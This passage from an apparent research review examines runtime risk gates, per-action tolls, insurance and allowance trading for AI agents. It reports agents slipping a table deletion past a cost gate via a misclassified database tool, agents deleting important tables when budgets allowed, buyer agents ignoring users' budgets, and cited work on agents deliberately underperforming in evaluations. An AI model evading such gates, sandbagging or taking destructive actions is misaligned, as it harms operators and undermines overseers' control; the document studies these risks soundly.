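On SafetyDrift, the predictor intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. But task type alone almost determines which of those runs end in a violation, and the predictor's input includes the user's instructions, so it may have partly learned to recognise risky kinds of task. Its results on the other benchmarks were weaker, but those benchmarks mostly test immediate dangers, so they don't show whether it can track accumulating risk in unfamiliar tasks.

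DreamGuard was also tested with a live agent using GPT-5.1. Across 100 test cases, it raised the number of unsafe cases handled safely from 9 of 48 (18.75%) to 35 (72.9%). The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks, compared with 49 without protection. The next-best system completed just as many harmless tasks and handled 32 unsafe cases safely, only three fewer than DreamGuard.

Lin and colleagues also removed the estimate of accumulated risk and tested the predictor on ASSE-Security again. It caught slightly more unsafe runs (83.4%) but wrongly flagged 24.9% of safe ones, up from 9.8%. In this test, keeping track of earlier steps mainly prevented false alarms.

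DreamGuard scores accumulated risk by averaging recent estimates, with less weight on older ones, so the score can fall after a series of safe steps. This makes sense for a warning system, but it means the score is not a budget. An agent that spread ten risky actions over a long task might never trigger a warning, whereas a budget would count all ten.

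## Charging AI agents a price for each risky action

Several proposals from 2026 would charge real money for an AI agent's actions, whereas the charges in a fleet's ledger or a task budget are only bookkeeping entries. An insurer or a reserve fund would price each action before the agent takes it, and the agent's operator (the company that runs it) or its customer would pay.

### A toll for each action

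*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a runtime that charges an agent a toll for every action that changes something outside the agent and that the agent can't freely undo, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database. If the toll exceeds the remaining budget, the runtime blocks the action, replaces it with a safer version or sends it to a person.

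The safer version, called the safe default, commits the operator to as little as possible. For paying an invoice, it is drafting the payment for approval. For deleting a table, it is recording the proposed deletion. The toll is the extra risk of the real action:

toll = ρ(loss from the action) − ρ(loss from the safe default)

Here ρ is a measure of risk, and a negative result counts as zero. If the risk of paying an invoice is $40, and the risk of the safe default, only drafting the payment, is $15 because the payment might then be late, the toll is $25. The contract fixes the safe default in advance so that an operator can't name a risky one afterwards to reduce the toll.

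Chen mostly uses the entropic risk measure:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)]

The parameter γ determines how much extra weight large losses get. Unlike value-at-risk, this measure always includes rare disasters. But the toll depends heavily on γ, which someone has to choose. For a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss is $10, and the toll is about $17 if γ is 0.0001, $275 if it is 0.0005 and $3,137 if it is 0.001.

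The runtime rarely has time to calculate tolls exactly, so it deducts a cautious estimate of each one from the budget. Chen proves that if there is at least a 95% chance that no estimate is too low, there is at least a 95% chance that the true tolls add up to no more than the budget. This is because the runtime never deducts more than the budget in total, and when no estimate is too low, the true tolls are no higher than the deductions.

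This guarantee applies only to tolls, so an action with a $17 toll can still lose $10,000. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee by requiring each deduction to be large enough to cover the action's actual extra loss with high probability. By the union bound, if each of 100 deductions has at most a 0.05% chance of falling short, total losses stay within total deductions at least 95% of the time. But like value-at-risk, this condition allows a deduction of zero for a sufficiently rare disaster.

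### Why splitting an action doesn't lower its toll

Under the entropic measure, tolls rise faster than the amount at stake, which gives operators a reason to split an action into smaller ones. With γ at 0.0001, a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000 has a toll of $17.17, while two separate 0.1% chances of losing $5,000 have a combined toll of $12.97.

Chen's answer is to charge for the running total. The contract defines a boundary, such as one company's refunds in one currency over a rolling period. A function Φ gives the total toll for a total amount E, and each new action pays only the increase:

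toll = Φ(E + new amount) − Φ(E)

When you add up the tolls for a series of actions, everything cancels except the first and last values of Φ, so the total doesn't depend on how many pieces the operator splits the work into. Economists call this a no-arbitrage result because nobody can profit by rearranging the same transactions.

*Insuring Every Action* gives an example in which Φ is zero up to $50 and 1.5 × (E − 50) above that. A single $500 refund has a toll of $675. If an agent instead issues ten $50 coupons, the first is free and the other nine cost $75 each, also $675 in total. Under a rule that waived the toll for any single payment of up to $50, all ten would be free.

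Equal tolls don't stop an agent from carrying out part of a split action. With a budget of $500, the runtime would refuse the refund but allow the first seven coupons, worth $350. Chen therefore requires the runtime to price the whole bundle before releasing any of it. To do this, the runtime must recognise that the coupons belong together, which is harder if the agent requests them on different days.

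### Where the result stops

The result applies only to actions counted in the same total, so an operator could still pay less by opening new sessions, moving payments to a related company, using a second agent as a proxy or relabelling the action. The result also assumes that risk depends only on the total. That is reasonable for refunds, but ten documents can be harmless or dangerous depending on which ten they are.

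Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, tries to close the first gap. In one example, an operator has $1,000 of refunds to make, and the first $100 in each session is free. The operator can avoid the toll by splitting the refunds evenly across ten sessions. If the contract instead adds up all refunds under common control and charges 50 cents per dollar, the toll is $500 however the operator divides them.

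The proof assumes that the insurer can identify every session, agent and company under common control. In practice, identifying them is most of the difficulty, because an operator can evade the rule by setting up a company that appears unrelated. Auditors and courts would have to detect this.

### Testing the gate

*Insuring Every Action* sorts tool calls into seven classes. Reading, adding new records and making small payments are free. The other four classes are changes to existing records, destructive actions, large payments and commitments to outsiders. The paper tests the gate on databases, refunds and public records of retail and airline agents.

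For the main database test, Chen recorded 360 runs by three models and replayed them with different budgets. Without a gate, the average loss was about $1,075.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs in which the agent carried out a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53% |

Most of the protection disappears between 6,250 and 6,500, when the budget becomes large enough for the agent to delete a table. The gate doesn't check whether the deletion is a mistake. At smaller budgets it works like a ban on deletions, and an explicit ban would have been simpler to write.

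The refund simulation gives better evidence for pricing. A fixed cap on each action let through about 75% of the agent's authority (a weighted share of the actions it wanted to take), and losses averaged $287. The gate with a budget of 700 let through 77%, and losses averaged $147. The gate did better because it distinguished between kinds of payment. But the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen specified the losses.

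Attack tests showed that an agent can get around its budget if the runtime misclassifies an action. When an agent hid a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database tool, the runtime treated it as an outside commitment and deducted 230 instead of 1,000, so a budget of 500 was enough for the deletion to go ahead. Chen fixed this by having the software inspect the command itself, but the fix covers only the patterns in the test.

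### Insurance for the customer

Chen's first two papers address how much to set aside, but not who supplies the reserve. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) specifies who pays. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If the agent also needs the customer's money in advance, for example to trade with, the customer can buy cover from an underwriter. The company providing the agent may have to post collateral, which it loses if the agent fails.

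The underwriter estimates the probability of failure, p, and demands a share s of the money as collateral. The share rises with p along an S-shaped curve. The premium covers the rest:

premium = p × (1 − s) × amount × (1 + λ)

The loading, λ, pays for the underwriter's costs and profit. Suppose the amount is $1,000, p is 15%, s is one half and λ is 20%. The provider posts $500 as collateral and the customer pays a $90 premium. If the agent loses the money, the customer gets back $500 from the collateral and $500 from the underwriter.

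Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no loading, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 100%, they bought cover for 13% of jobs and losses fell by 24%.

The reductions look larger than they are because the losses don't include the premiums customers paid. Some of the benefit also came from cancellations. Customers cancelled half of the jobs for which providers refused to post collateral, and the number of failures fell by 12–23%.

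### Pricing from records of past work

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, want insurers to set prices from traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. They argue that a price for each model is too crude, since the same mistake might cost a bank far more than a small software company. Their formula scores each step, mainly by how irreversible it is, and combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. The premium is

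premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × expected shortfall of the claim

where θ and λ are loadings. The customer bears the deductible, a share of the remaining loss, and anything above the policy's limit. Suppose an agent causes a $60,000 loss under a policy with a $10,000 deductible, a $40,000 limit and a 10% customer share. The insurer pays $36,000 and the customer bears $24,000.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, pricing by trace reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses with the same kind of formula, which makes this reduction weaker evidence. Experts who audited 300 of the resulting labels accepted 295, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. No insurer has yet published a history of claims for AI agents.

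Results on real behaviour were less encouraging. Across 5,000 recorded coding tasks, the risk score gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses and only changed who paid for them. When the scores behind those premiums were used to trigger a review or a sandbox before risky steps, the expected shortfall on 1,000 real coding tasks fell by 72%. This required reviewing 19% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51% to achieve the same protection.

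| Proposal | Who bears a loss | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Insuring Every Action* | A reserve, whose supplier is left open | A cautious estimate of the extra loss compared with the safe default |
| Hua and colleagues | The provider's collateral first, then the underwriter; the customer if there is no cover | The underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure |
| Xu and colleagues | The insurer, after the customer's deductible and share, up to a limit | Past traces, the customer's assets and the policy's terms |

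### Does a price motivate an AI agent?

IBM's market relied on employees who wanted a bonus, but an AI agent earns no wage and loses nothing when its operator pays for a risky action. The price can affect the agent's behaviour only through its training, its instructions or a runtime that blocks the action.

The clearest evidence supports refusing actions that exceed the budget. In a live test by Chen, three models worked on two database tasks in which a wrong deletion would cause a loss. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs. After the first refusal, the agents proposed another 1.0 to 2.4 priced actions on average, depending on the model and the task. When the budget rose to 6,500, two of the models each deleted an important table in all five runs, using nearly all of the budget. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Chen didn't test whether telling agents the price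 would change what they proposed.

Instructions seem to have some effect, but not a reliable one. Heng's teams of agents used fewer commands when they could see a live count, yet most still exceeded their limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained on behalf of buyers and sellers. Some buyer agents ignored the user's budget, and some paid more than the retail price. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow a budget more closely.

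Developers could make the price affect the agent's behavior directly by subtracting tolls from its reward during training. This might teach the agent to choose safer actions, but it might also teach it to look for dangerous actions with low tolls. Chen declines to claim that tolls make agents safer, for three reasons. An agent that avoids one charged action may cause worse harm elsewhere. It may have no safer alternative and stop working. And discouraging risk at each step doesn't necessarily reduce risk overall.

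Rewards are also hard to design for an agent whose goals nobody knows. An employer can assume that most employees like money, but a developer has no equally safe assumption about what an AI agent wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies reward schedules for such agents, including those that hide what they are like, for example by deliberately doing badly in an evaluation.

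The operator does care about money, so tolls should mainly influence the operator's choice of model, tools and permissions. In Chen's live test, an operator who paid for losses would have preferred DeepSeek-V3.1, which lost $540 on average in the table task, to the other two models, which lost $1,350. (Five runs each are too few to show that it is safer in general.)

But operators can also game the contract. Chen's third paper describes a contract under which an invalid request from an agent counts as a safe outcome and incurs no toll. In one example, a successful action is worth $1,350 to the operator, the average toll is $7,131 and a failed task costs $500. The operator loses about $5,781 per action with a reliable model, but only $500 with one that never produces a valid request. Chen recommends charging about $5,280 for each invalid request to make the two losses equal.

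With those figures, an operator would do better to switch off both models. The toll is about five times the average actual loss. An operator might accept setting aside that much capital if it later got the money back, but a fee that high would rule out most useful work.

### Operators who can't pay

A price is a weak deterrent for an operator with little to lose. Suppose an operator has $50,000 and considers an action that earns $2,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10,000, but the operator can lose at most $50,000, so its expected cost is only $500 and the action looks profitable.

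A toll of $10,000 would prevent this because the operator has to pay before acting, which is an advantage over suing afterwards. Collateral works in a similar way. Both favour large companies, since a small operator with a safe agent may be unable to put up the money.

Penalties for cheating still come after the fact. Chen considers an operator who saves $200 in tolls by declaring a more reliable model than the one it uses. To deter this, the penalty must be at least $667 (200 / 0.3) if the insurer detects 30% of cases, and at least $20,000 if it detects only 1%. In the second case, an operator with only $5,000 to lose would still gain by cheating. The proof doesn't cap the penalty, although Chen accepts that financial penalties can't ensure honesty when detection is very rare.

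Insurers can run out of money too. The simulation by Hua and colleagues counted customers as fully repaid even when the underwriter was in debt. Xu and colleagues tested whether premiums would cover one period's claims and costs. With the heaviest loading for extreme losses, premiums were enough 80% of the time, compared with 4.5% without it, but fewer customers bought the insurance. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and neither better records nor more customers would protect an insurer against that. Xu and colleagues suggest limits on cover, reinsurance or government support.

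The insurance industry is nonetheless interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a blueprint for insuring AI agents, with contributors from the insurer QBE and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

### Harms that money can't repair

Hua and colleagues list privacy violations, defamation and psychological harm among the kinds of damage that have no agreed price. If police had arrested someone because of Claude Haiku 4.5's false homicide tip, a payment might have compensated that person for lost wages, but it could not have given back the time in custody. An insurer could still pick a figure, such as $50,000 for each leaked medical record, but an operator with enough money could then treat the charge as permission and keep paying it.

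Chen's *Insuring Every Action* shows the same tension in its treatment of outside commitments. It says that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget", yet its runtime prices these commitments. In the airline test, agents could make bookings once the budget reached 750. Pricing is reasonable for a flight, which someone can usually cancel for a fee, but not for a message that reveals a patient's diagnosis.

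For harms of that kind, an operator needs a refusal that no payment can override, like IBM's hard boundary. Xu and colleagues go further and consider insurance workable only for agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. A general-purpose agent that sets its own goals has no comparable record from which to calculate a premium.

### Selling unused allowance

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no proposal that would let AI agents or their operators sell unused risk allowance to each other, and no test of such a market. The closest mechanism is delegation, which involves no price. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a paper on agents' permissions, does cite IBM's earlier market and the irreversibility budget.

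Trading risk allowances can let agents produce more value at the same total risk. Suppose two agents each have an allowance of $1,000 in expected loss. Each action by agent A produces $30 of value and adds $10 of expected loss, while each action by agent B produces $25 and adds $40. Without trade, A takes 100 actions and B takes 25, for a combined value of $3,625. If B's operator sells its whole allowance to A's operator, A can take 200 actions and produce $6,000, while the total expected loss stays at $2,000.

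Now suppose the system charges B only $5 per action, although the true risk is still $40. Each dollar of allowance now produces $5 of value for B and $3 for A, so B's operator outbids A's and buys all the allowance.

| | Value produced | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct charges, no trade | $3,625 | $2,000 |
| Correct charges, trade | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| B undercharged, no trade | $8,000 | $9,000 |
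| B undercharged, trade | $10,000 | $16,000 |

The ledger shows $2,000 of risk in every case. With the wrong charge, the fixed allowances at least kept half of the total away from B. Trading removed that protection and turned an overall loss of $1,000 into one of $6,000. The insurance simulation by Hua and colleagues showed a similar shift towards underpriced risk. When the underwriter wrongly estimated every risk at zero, it offered cover for free, customers took it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483.

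IBM's market has two safeguards that would also reduce the damage here. It caps each buyer, and it raises charges as the buyer's total rises, which Chen's function Φ allows. Because allowance tends to go to actions whose charges are low relative to their value, auditors could use heavy buying to decide which charges to check first. Heavy buying wouldn't prove that a charge was wrong, since an agent with unusually valuable work would also buy a lot.

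The agents would also have to be competent traders. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some sellers accepted less than their costs, some negotiations never ended, and buyers with large budgets gave in sooner than those with small ones. An agent that bargained this badly for risk allowance could leave its operator without enough allowance for essential work.

It is also unclear who needs such a market. A company that runs all its own agents can move allowance between them itself, as the MIT vehicles' software does. Separate operators who pay accurate tolls for every action don't need to trade either, because each can buy as much risk as its work justifies. Trade becomes useful when a regulator or an insurer fixes a total for many independent operators and doesn't know whose work is most valuable. Operators also have the strongest reason to understate their risks in that setting.
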